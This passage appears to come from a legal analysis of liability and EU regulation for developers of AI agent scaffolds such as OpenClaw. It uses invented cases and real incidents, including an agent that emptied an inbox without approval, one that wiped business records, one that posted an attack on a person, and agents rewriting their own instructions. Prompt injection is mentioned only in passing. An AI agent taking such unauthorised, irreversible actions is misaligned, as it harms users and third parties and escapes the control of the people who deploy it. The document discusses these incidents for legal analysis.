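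In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that developers can generally avoid harm at the lowest cost because they choose the training data, the model's design and the safeguards. A developer who writes only the scaffold chooses only some of the safeguards. The argument still applies to that developer in Case C, where the missing safeguard was a permission check, but it would not apply if the agent gave a customer false information in ordinary conversation. Herbosch also wants users held accountable when they understand a tool's risks and use it recklessly. On that view, the small business in Case C bears more of the blame if the installation screen explained the default than if the explanation was hard to find in the documentation.

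### Causation and misuse

The stranger must next show that reasonable care would, more likely than not, have prevented the loss. With the numbers above, confirmation would have stopped 100 of the 150 errors, so there is a two in three chance that it would have prevented any one victim's loss. That is enough if there is no other evidence, but courts are wary of bare statistics. A log showing that the business approved every prompt would carry more weight.

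Suppose instead that confirmation cuts errors only from 3 to 2 per 10,000, but the average loss is $6,000. The step now prevents 50 × $6,000 = $300,000 in losses, so leaving it out is still careless. But the step had only a one-in-three chance of helping any given victim, so all 150 lose their claims and the careless developer pays nothing. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which a court multiplies the damages by the probability that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. Each victim would then receive $2,000, for a total of $300,000, which equals the loss the developer could have prevented. The rule therefore gives developers the right incentive even when no single victim can prove causation. However, US courts have mostly confined it to medical cases, and some states reject it even there.

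The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) count an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk. They say that published incidents of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions have put organisations that deploy agents on notice. The argument applies at least as well to framework developers, who receive the bug reports, but it has less force for harms with no record of past incidents. In California, section 1714.46 also stops a developer from defending a claim simply by saying that the agent acted autonomously.

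A user's deliberate crime often relieves earlier contributors of liability, but not when their own conduct was careless because it risked that kind of misconduct. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the contest had encouraged that kind of driving. The same argument could be made against a scaffold whose design or marketing encouraged users to deceive people. The framework in Case A did nothing to encourage fraud, and its user had to remove a safeguard to commit it.

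Ordinary carelessness by users is much easier to foresee, so the business's failure to change the default in Case C would probably reduce the developer's share of the damages without ending the claim.

### Damage

Under negligence law, someone who carelessly causes financial loss without injuring the claimant or damaging the claimant's property generally does not have to pay for it. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that those businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. Financial losses spread from an accident with no obvious stopping point, and the court did not want to set an arbitrary limit.

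This rule is an obstacle to many claims about agents. The pensioners in Case A lost money, and so did the Swiss businessman to whom Sebastian Heyneman's agent promised a sponsorship, if he lost anything. The rule has exceptions for some close relationships, and a few courts have allowed claims over careless handling of data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue a hospital group for failing to protect personal data that criminals then stole, although the employees' losses were financial.

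Deleted records are harder to classify. The agent in Case C damaged property if the records count as property, but if they are only information, their owner suffered a financial loss and probably has no negligence claim, however careless the developer was. American courts have mostly addressed this question in insurance disputes, and they disagree. A federal court in Arizona decided in 2000 that a computer's loss of its programming was physical damage, but a federal appeals court decided in 2003, in a case about America Online, that software and data were not tangible property.

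The law deals with false statements mainly through defamation, a separate tort. A negligence claim against OpenClaw's developers would have been of little use to Scott Shambaugh, because the agent's post attacked his reputation but did not harm him physically.

### When software counts as a product

Claimants can rely on strict product liability in the full sense mainly for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, like a cracked bottle. A bad permission rule appears in every copy of a scaffold, so it is a design defect. For design defects, courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. Hyperdimensional traces this approach to a 1998 Restatement, a statement of the law that the American Law Institute publishes as guidance for judges, and describes the approach as more like negligence than strict liability.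 Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect and make developers strictly liable for it. That change would mainly affect model providers.

The claimant must first show that software is a product. The same Restatement defines a product as tangible property, but extends the term to other things distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have tended to separate a thing from the ideas it contains. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms could not bring a product claim against its publisher, because the information in a book is not a product. A more recent case concerned a Snapchat filter that showed how fast a user was moving and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In 2021, a federal appeals court decided only that the parents of young men killed in a crash could go ahead with their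 claim of negligent design. It did not find Snap liable, although Hyperdimensional writes that Snap "has been found to have tort liability" for the filter.

The best-known decision about an AI application is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims arising from ideas or expression in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component.

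The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court had ruled. *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's decision, made at a stage when she had to assume the allegations were true. Other judges may follow it but don't have to.

Judge Conway's distinction applies well to agents. A missing spending limit or confirmation step is plainly part of how the app works. A claim about an insulting blog post is closer to being about expression, although a lawyer could still frame it as a complaint that the scaffold published the post without anyone's approval.

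Another limit, which matters more to small developers, is that US product liability applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products. A hobbyist who posts a framework for free is probably exempt and faces only negligence claims. A company that gives its framework away to attract paying customers has a much weaker argument that it is exempt.

### Safer designs and warnings

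Frankfurt Kurnit lists the design defects a claimant might allege in an agent: inadequate guardrails, no human approval for high-stakes actions, and no testing against foreseeable misuse. Courts will probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. In Case C the safer design already exists, because the author wrote a confirmation step but shipped it switched off. The parties would then argue about cost, and the figures from the negligence example would apply again.

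A claimant can also allege a failure to warn. Warnings are most useful to whoever can act on them, in practice the deployer. The owner of the wiped records never saw the framework's documentation. A warning also generally doesn't excuse a danger that the developer could reasonably have designed out. Frank documentation like OpenClaw's can therefore help either side. Its notice to operators that commands run without approval by default strengthens the case against a business that ignored it, but also shows that the developers knew about the danger and chose not to remove it.

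### Component or finished product?

Under US law, the supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product only if the component was itself defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. A company that sells a sound general-purpose valve does not have to study every machine its customers build around it.

Whether a scaffold is a component depends on how the developer supplies it. A code library that programmers use to build their own agents is a component. A hosted wrapper is a finished product with the model as one of its parts, which fits Garcia's claim against Google. OpenClaw lies between the two. It has no model of its own, but it runs as a complete agent once the user connects one. A drill is a finished product even though it needs a bit, and OpenClaw seems similar because its developers chose the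 tools, memory and default permissions that turn a model into an agent.

Calling software a component protects developers less than they might hope. The developer in Case A shipped a framework with confirmation on and had no part in what the user built, so the component rule is a good defence. The developer in Case C could call the framework a component and still lose, because the dangerous default was in the component itself. Developers who help a customer connect the model and set its permissions may also lose the defence, even if their own code is sound. The seller of a finished agent may have to answer for defects in parts it bought, so a company selling a wrapper could be liable for a defective model it had no means of repairing.

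### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Manufacturers must compensate people for damage from defective products even if nobody proves the manufacturer was careless. Software is a product under the Directive whether it runs on the user's computer or on a company's servers, and the text specifically mentions AI systems. Hyperdimensional's aside that EU liability rules do not apply to any AI systems is wrong about this law. The European Commission did abandon a separate proposal on AI liability, and Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing such rules back.

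Anyone who develops a product, or sells it under their own name, counts as its manufacturer. So a company that puts its brand on an agent can't avoid liability by referring the victim to the model provider. A manufacturer is liable for defects in any component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The component's maker is also liable if the defective component made the product defective, unless the fault lay in the product's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. When both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. A manufacturer that integrates a small company's software can agree by contract not to recover that money from the company, but no contract can limit what either owes the victim.

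These rules treat wrappers differently from open-ended frameworks. The company in Case B chose a model and built its product around it, so it is responsible for the model's defects. A manufacturer does not take responsibility for a component merely by making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands. The developer of a framework that works with any model is therefore probably responsible only for the framework. That developer still has to account for the model when designing the framework, because courts judge a product's safety partly by the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it.

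**Modified software.** Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, also becomes a manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications professional preparing a first app for outside users, concludes that anyone who copies an open-source project, reworks it and supplies it to customers should expect to be treated as its manufacturer. The new manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect.

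**Free software.** The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software supplied at no charge, including by a company, can still be commercial. It is commercial if its supplier takes personal data in exchange and uses it for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Supply by a non-profit is normally exempt unless it takes place in the course of a commercial activity. This suggests that the OpenClaw Foundation is exempt, although a claimant could argue that its corporate donors and paid engineers make its activity commercial. A company that builds the code into a commercial product is not exempt and is liable for defects in the free code as if it had written the code itself.

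The preamble also excludes "the mere source code of software", which it treats as information. Developers would be reading this exclusion too broadly if they argued that publishing a framework on a code-hosting site never counts as supplying a product. Open-source projects publish their source code by definition, so on that reading they would hardly need their own exemption.

**Control after release.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The claim that a developer loses control at release is therefore much weaker in the EU, at least for commercial projects that are still maintained. The developer is not liable when the owner fails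 to install an update that would have fixed the problem.

### Proving a defect in the EU

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable. Warnings alone can't make an unsafe product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". An agent that rewrites its own standing instructions fits that description quite well. Releasing a safer version later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

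The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and may require the defendant to present it in an understandable form. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect when the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or when an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

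The presumption most useful to people hurt by agents covers technically complex cases. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

Disclosure is less helpful when the agent ran on a computer that isn't the developer's. The Directive requires a defendant to hand over evidence at its disposal and leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. OpenClaw keeps its session transcripts on the operator's machine. A victim who sued only the commercial developer of a scaffold that stores transcripts this way might get design documents and test results but not the record of what the agent did.

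Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the developer knew. Prompt injection is well documented, including by OpenClaw's own developers, so a scaffold developer could hardly use the defence for failing to anticipate it. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim, so a developer whose defective scaffold lets a hacker in owes full compensation. The victim's own carelessness can reduce that compensation.

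### Which losses count

The Directive makes proof easier but covers only a short list of losses. Only natural persons are entitled to compensation, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), this means that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

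| What the stranger lost | EU Directive | US negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Health, through physical injury | Covered | Covered |
| Health, through psychological illness | Covered if medically recognised | Depends on the state; often requires physical injury or danger |
| Family photos, deleted | Covered, unless the owner can restore them at no cost | Unsettled, because data may not count as property |
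| Business records, deleted | Not covered | Unsettled for the same reason |
| Savings, through fraud | Not covered | Usually not recoverable |
| Privacy, through a leaked file | Not covered | Courts disagree |

Victims can still bring claims under contract, data-protection law or national fault-based rules for what the Directive does not cover. Under the Directive, a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

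### Where the new rules apply

The Directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction moved this date from 9 December. Software already on the market stays under the 1985 law, which left unclear whether software was a product. A later update that substantially modifies old software brings it under the new rules.

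Each member state has to pass its own law to put the Directive into effect, and many are behind schedule. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament then passed its new act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. On 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's draft.

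A victim in a country that misses the deadline can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Januschewsky advises small developers to act as though the new rules already applied.

Member states may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the Directive allows it. Finland will use one such exception to continue denying manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for victims to benefit from the presumption in complex cases. The Directive does not expressly permit that variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

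### The invented cases under both systems

The author in Case A has good defenses in both the United States and the EU. In the United States, the author can point out that the pensioners' losses are purely financial, that a stranger committed the fraud deliberately, and that the framework was sound when released. In the EU, the author is exempt if the project is non-commercial. Even a company that published the framework commercially would owe nothing under the Directive, because it does not cover stolen savings. The pensioners have a strong claim against the fraudster but are unlikely to collect.

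In Case B, the office assistant sent the claimant's file to another client. A US claimant can find good evidence of carelessness in the company's logs and in its failure to make the software check recipients. Recovering damages is harder, because many courts would treat a business deal lost through the leak as a purely financial loss, though *Dittman* gives the claimant an argument in Pennsylvania. The EU Directive does not cover the leak.

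The company's position in the EU is very different if the harm is a personal injury. Suppose a clinic uses the same assistant, and it sends a patient the wrong dosage instructions, which the patient follows and falls ill. The company is liable for the injury if the assistant was defective, even if the defect was in the model and the company took all reasonable care. In the United States, the injury would remove the problem of financial loss, but the patient would probably still have to show that the company was careless or that a safer design was feasible.

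Case C has the best evidence of fault, because the author had a safer default ready and did not use it, but the business may not be able to recover damages for its loss. An American court might reject the claim by holding that deleted records are not property. If it accepted the claim, it would probably assign part of the fault to the small business, especially if the business kept no backups. In the EU, the records fall outside the Directive because the business used them for its work, and a non-commercial author would be exempt anyway.

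The same framework would be much riskier for a company that supplied it commercially to households. If an agent on a home computer deleted the only copies of a family's photographs, the loss would be on the EU list. The family would not have to prove the company was careless, and a warning in the documentation would not make the default safe.

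## Duties that statutes place on scaffold developers

Negligence and product liability claims require an injury. Regulatory statutes, by contrast, assign duties to companies according to their role in the supply chain, and an authority can fine a company that neglects its duties even if nobody has been hurt. A breach can also help a victim's later claim, for example by triggering the EU's presumption that a product was defective.

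Dividing duties by role works well when the company in each role knows the risks and can control them. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why this often fails with agents. Suppliers keep their knowledge private for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Other risks arise only when parts from different companies interact, so they may not appear until the finished agent runs.

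### Roles in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates models and systems separately. Four roles matter here.

- The **provider of a general-purpose AI model** develops a model that can competently do many different tasks, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free.
- The **provider of an AI system** does the same with a system, or puts one into service under its own name. A system can contain another company's model.
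- The **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority. People who run an agent for private, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act, although they are in the ordinary sense.
- A **component supplier** (a convenient label, not the Act's own) supplies a model, tool, service or other part that goes into someone else's high-risk system.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, say this was deliberate, because lawmakers wanted a definition that would survive changes in technology. An agent built on another company's model therefore involves both a regulated model and a regulated system, and different companies are often responsible for each. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* likewise says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts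 as a system because it usually has some kind of interface.

A framework with no model attached is harder to place. The Act's definition of an AI system, like California's definition of artificial intelligence, requires inference, which a bare framework doesn't do. It is more naturally a tool or component. On that reading, the developers in the first three invented cases fall into these roles:

| Case | The developer | Others involved |
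|---|---|---|
| A: free framework, later used for fraud | Supplier of a free tool | The user who assembled the agent probably counts as its provider |
| B: paid, hosted office assistant | Provider of an AI system | The model company is the model's provider, and a business subscriber is the deployer |
| C: free framework, confirmation switched off | Supplier of a free tool | The small business is the deployer and, having assembled the agent, arguably its provider too |

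Even if a court treated the frameworks in Cases A and C as complete systems, the Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

Few duties follow from these roles so far. The company in Case B must ensure people know they are dealing with an AI, under transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026. In Case A, the fraud itself may be illegal under the Act, which bans AI practices that exploit age-related vulnerabilities and cause significant harm. The Commission says compliance with this ban may require safeguards in an agent's design where such harm is reasonably likely. That could affect a company selling an agent for cold-calling the elderly, but applying it to a developer whose general framework was altered by a stranger is hard to justify.

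None of these rules obliges the author in Case C to switch confirmation on. The Act keeps requirements of that kind for high-risk systems.

### High-risk systems and the new dates

A system is high-risk in two situations. The first is when it is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is when its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice.

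The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation, build in logging, and let people oversee and stop the system. It must also meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, assess the system's conformity before release, and report serious incidents afterwards. Many of these duties concern the scaffold directly. Nannini and colleagues argue that a cybersecurity standard for agents that use tools must address privileges in the system's architecture, outside the model. On that view, an instruction to "confirm before acting" would not be enough unless code enforced it. The OpenClaw agent that emptied an inbox had such an instruction, but no code enforced it.

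They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An agent that edits its own standing instructions, as OpenClaw's can, would need at least a reliable record of every edit before anyone could lawfully sell it for screening job applicants.

These duties have not started yet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out the change of dates made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law:

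| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The preamble to the Omnibus's official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess systems. Older systems come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Scaffolds change so often that few commercial ones are likely to benefit from this exemption for long.

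Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office will generally supervise an agent when the same company or corporate group made both the agent and the model. National authorities supervise agents built on another company's model. A small scaffold developer selling such an agent in several countries may therefore deal with several authorities, while OpenAI deals mainly with one for its own agents. However, the Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system that the Act had offered only to the very smallest.

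### How a customer becomes the provider

Software can become high-risk after release if someone puts it to a new use, even if the software itself doesn't change. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants, which is a use on the Act's high-risk list.

Article 25 decides who answers for the change. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces with the Omnibus amendments marked, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

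1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a recruitment agency subscribes to the office assistant in Case B and sets it to rank job applicants. If the assistant was not already high-risk, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the third rule, and the assistant's maker stops being the provider of that system. The agency must then document and test a scaffold it didn't write and a model that neither it nor the assistant's maker trained.

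A customer who turns an AI system into a high-risk one takes on every duty of a provider but plainly can't fulfil them alone, so Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate. Since the Omnibus, this duty to cooperate expressly covers technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can easily add such a statement, and a customer who ignores it still takes on all the provider's duties, with no right to the information needed to fulfil them.

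That may be fair to the developer, who said no, but it does little for the rejected job applicant, whose protection depends on the agency's ability to examine software it doesn't understand.

A duty to disclose known failure modes addresses suppliers who withhold information, but even a fully cooperative supplier can't disclose a flaw it has not found, or one that appears only when the agency connects the assistant to its own database. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone puts their model into a particular scaffold with particular tools. They conclude that risk management for agents has to continue during deployment.

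### What suppliers must hand over

Article 25 also requires anyone who supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process used in a high-risk system to make a written agreement with that system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For example, this duty would apply to a company that sells an agent framework to a maker of recruitment software.

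Written agreements suit a short chain of suppliers better than a long one. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a financial adviser agent that directs other agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each with its own model. The company selling the adviser may have no contract with most of the model providers. The agents may also call a search engine or another web service while running. It is hard to see how the company and the operator of that service would sign an agreement beforehand, since the operator may never learn that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

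Schnurr worries that suppliers who face vague or excessive demands for information will stop selling to makers of high-risk systems, including in medicine, where the benefits could be large. The paper recommends principle-based guidance tested on concrete cases, and warns against extending high-risk duties to every supplier of a general tool. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help small developers most because they can't afford to negotiate each agreement from scratch.

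The written-agreement rule does not apply to people who make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The authors in Cases A and C therefore have no duties under it, even if a company builds their framework into a system for grading exams. The company can read the code, but the author doesn't have to explain it. A web service that is free to use is not exempt, as Schnurr points out, unless its operator also releases it under an open-source licence.

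The exception is oddly narrower than the list of things that suppliers may provide. That list begins with AI systems and models, but the exception leaves out systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. A free framework is clearly a tool, but a free, complete agent looks more like a system, and its developer would have to rely on the Act's general exemption for free software, which applies only as long as the agent itself is not high-risk. For software like OpenClaw, which is complete except for the model, whether it is classed as a tool or a system could decide whether its developer is exempt.

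### When changing a model makes you its provider

A scaffold developer that became the provider of a general-purpose model would take on different and heavier duties, including preparing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the developer would also have to assess and reduce that risk.

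The Act does not explain when someone who modifies an existing model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fills the gap. The modification has to change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly, and the guidelines offer computing power as an indicator. The modifier becomes a provider if

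*C*(modification) > ⅓ × *C*(original)

where *C* is the computation used for training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

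The European Commission gives a common approximation for large language models, *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

*C*(original) ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. If a scaffold developer retrains the model on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations, the modification takes

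6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. To cross it, the developer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and presents the test as looking to the future.

Adding tools, memory and standing instructions to a model doesn't count towards the training computation threshold. Training computation is the computation used to update a model's parameters or otherwise build its capabilities before release. A scaffold changes only what the model receives and what happens to its replies, not its parameters. An agent can make millions of calls to a model, and use a great deal of computation, without training it.

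Adding tools can change what a model can do far more than a little retraining does. A model that could only describe a bank transfer can make one once a scaffold gives it a payment tool. The Act treats this as a change to the system, for which the system's provider is responsible. But most system providers have few duties unless the system is high-risk, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both miss a powerful scaffold on an ordinary model. Model providers partly make up for this. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, providers of the most capable models test them with tools and scaffolds attached.

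If a model's maker supplies it only outside the EU and has clearly excluded its use there, a scaffold developer who builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider, regardless of how much computation is involved. A developer using a downloaded model should therefore check the licence for territorial limits before releasing anything in Europe.

### Does a general-purpose agent have an intended purpose?

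Whether an agent is high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act depends on its *intended purpose*. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The definition is easy to apply to software that scores loan applications, but harder to apply to an agent framework, which can be used to sort photographs or shortlist job applicants when its developer may have had neither use in mind.

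Gardhouse and colleagues describe the law as unsettled. A provider may be able to keep an agent off the high-risk list by describing its purpose in terms that avoid the list, or authorities may be able to look past the description to how people use the agent. They warn that under the first reading, agents with large effects on people's lives could fall outside the Act's main duties, because nobody can predict where a general-purpose agent will be used.

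Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation in May 2026, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as "much-needed clarity".

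Providers can reasonably object that the draft comes close to treating any foreseeable use as intended unless the provider has ruled it out. The Act distinguishes intended purpose from *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. Article 25 also covers a general-purpose system "which has not been classified as high-risk" and later becomes so. If a provider's silence about the listed uses made a general-purpose agent high-risk from the start, that provision would apply only to agents whose providers had carefully excluded those uses. Schnurr's concern about high-risk duties turning into general ones applies here too.

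A provider who advertises an agent for any office task intends, in the ordinary sense, that customers use it for hiring, which is an office task. The provider can easily exclude hiring, and if it would rather keep those customers, it should accept the duties that come with them. This seems the better reading for finished commercial products. It also prevents a provider from disclaiming high-risk use in its terms to avoid helping customers under Article 25 while its salespeople demonstrate the agent to recruiters. If the exclusion is not genuine, the agent was high-risk from the beginning, and its maker was its provider.

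The argument is weaker for frameworks. A bare framework may not be an AI system, in which case its purpose doesn't matter. An open-source author also has fewer ways to exclude uses. Open-source licences by convention let anyone use the software for any purpose, so a licence that banned recruitment would not count as open source. The author can still exclude such uses in the documentation, but the licence would then allow what the documentation excludes, and under the draft, limits should be coherent across all materials.

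WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft treats connected agents as one system when each agent's output influences a decision. So a company can't keep an agent that gathers evidence about loan applicants out of the high-risk category by having a separate program make the decision.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing all of their agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Most agents have similar architectures, so a provider can tell little from the architecture about which rules apply. The advice is sound for a company with a finished product, but a framework developer can list only what the framework makes possible.

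The guidelines are still a draft. Even once adopted, they would not bind courts, and the final interpretation would rest with the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Most scaffolds will never be high-risk under the AI Act, but many commercial ones fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices. This law applies whether or not the software uses AI. Under this law, a company is a *manufacturer* if it supplies software on the EU market under its own name in the course of business, even if it charges nothing.

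A manufacturer must assess the security risks of its product and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must ship the product with secure default settings, check third-party components, and supply security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

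The rule on default settings could change how companies ship agents. A company that sold a product built on OpenClaw would have to justify to a regulator letting the agent run commands without approval by default, since prompt injection is a well-known attack. Case C is less clear because the agent misread an instruction and was not attacked. But manufacturers must also protect stored data against changes the user has not authorised, and mistakenly wiping a database is arguably such a change.

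The law mainly covers software that people install and any remote service the software needs to work. If customers reach the assistant in Case B only through a web browser, the law probably doesn't cover it. If the company also supplies a desktop app that depends on its servers, the law covers both the app and the servers.

The law treats free software more lightly. A hobbyist who earns nothing from a project is not a manufacturer, so the authors in Cases A and C probably have no duties. The law also creates the role of *open-source software steward* for organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to particular free software meant for commercial use and keep the project viable. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that it helps develop the software, report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but it cannot be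 fined. The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward, since it employs engineers and publishes code that companies build into their products, though an authority could call it a manufacturer if it began selling the software.

Companies that use free code in commercial products have the full duties, much as they do under EU product liability law. They must check the code before using it and tell its maintainers about any vulnerability they find.

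The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap only for high-risk systems. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers the latter. The Omnibus now repeats this rule in the AI Act itself.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has chosen guidance over statutory duties. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make named people accountable and require their approval at significant points, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do and how to use it responsibly. The framework affects scaffold developers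 mainly through their customers, who will find it hard to follow the advice if the software has no permission settings or logs.

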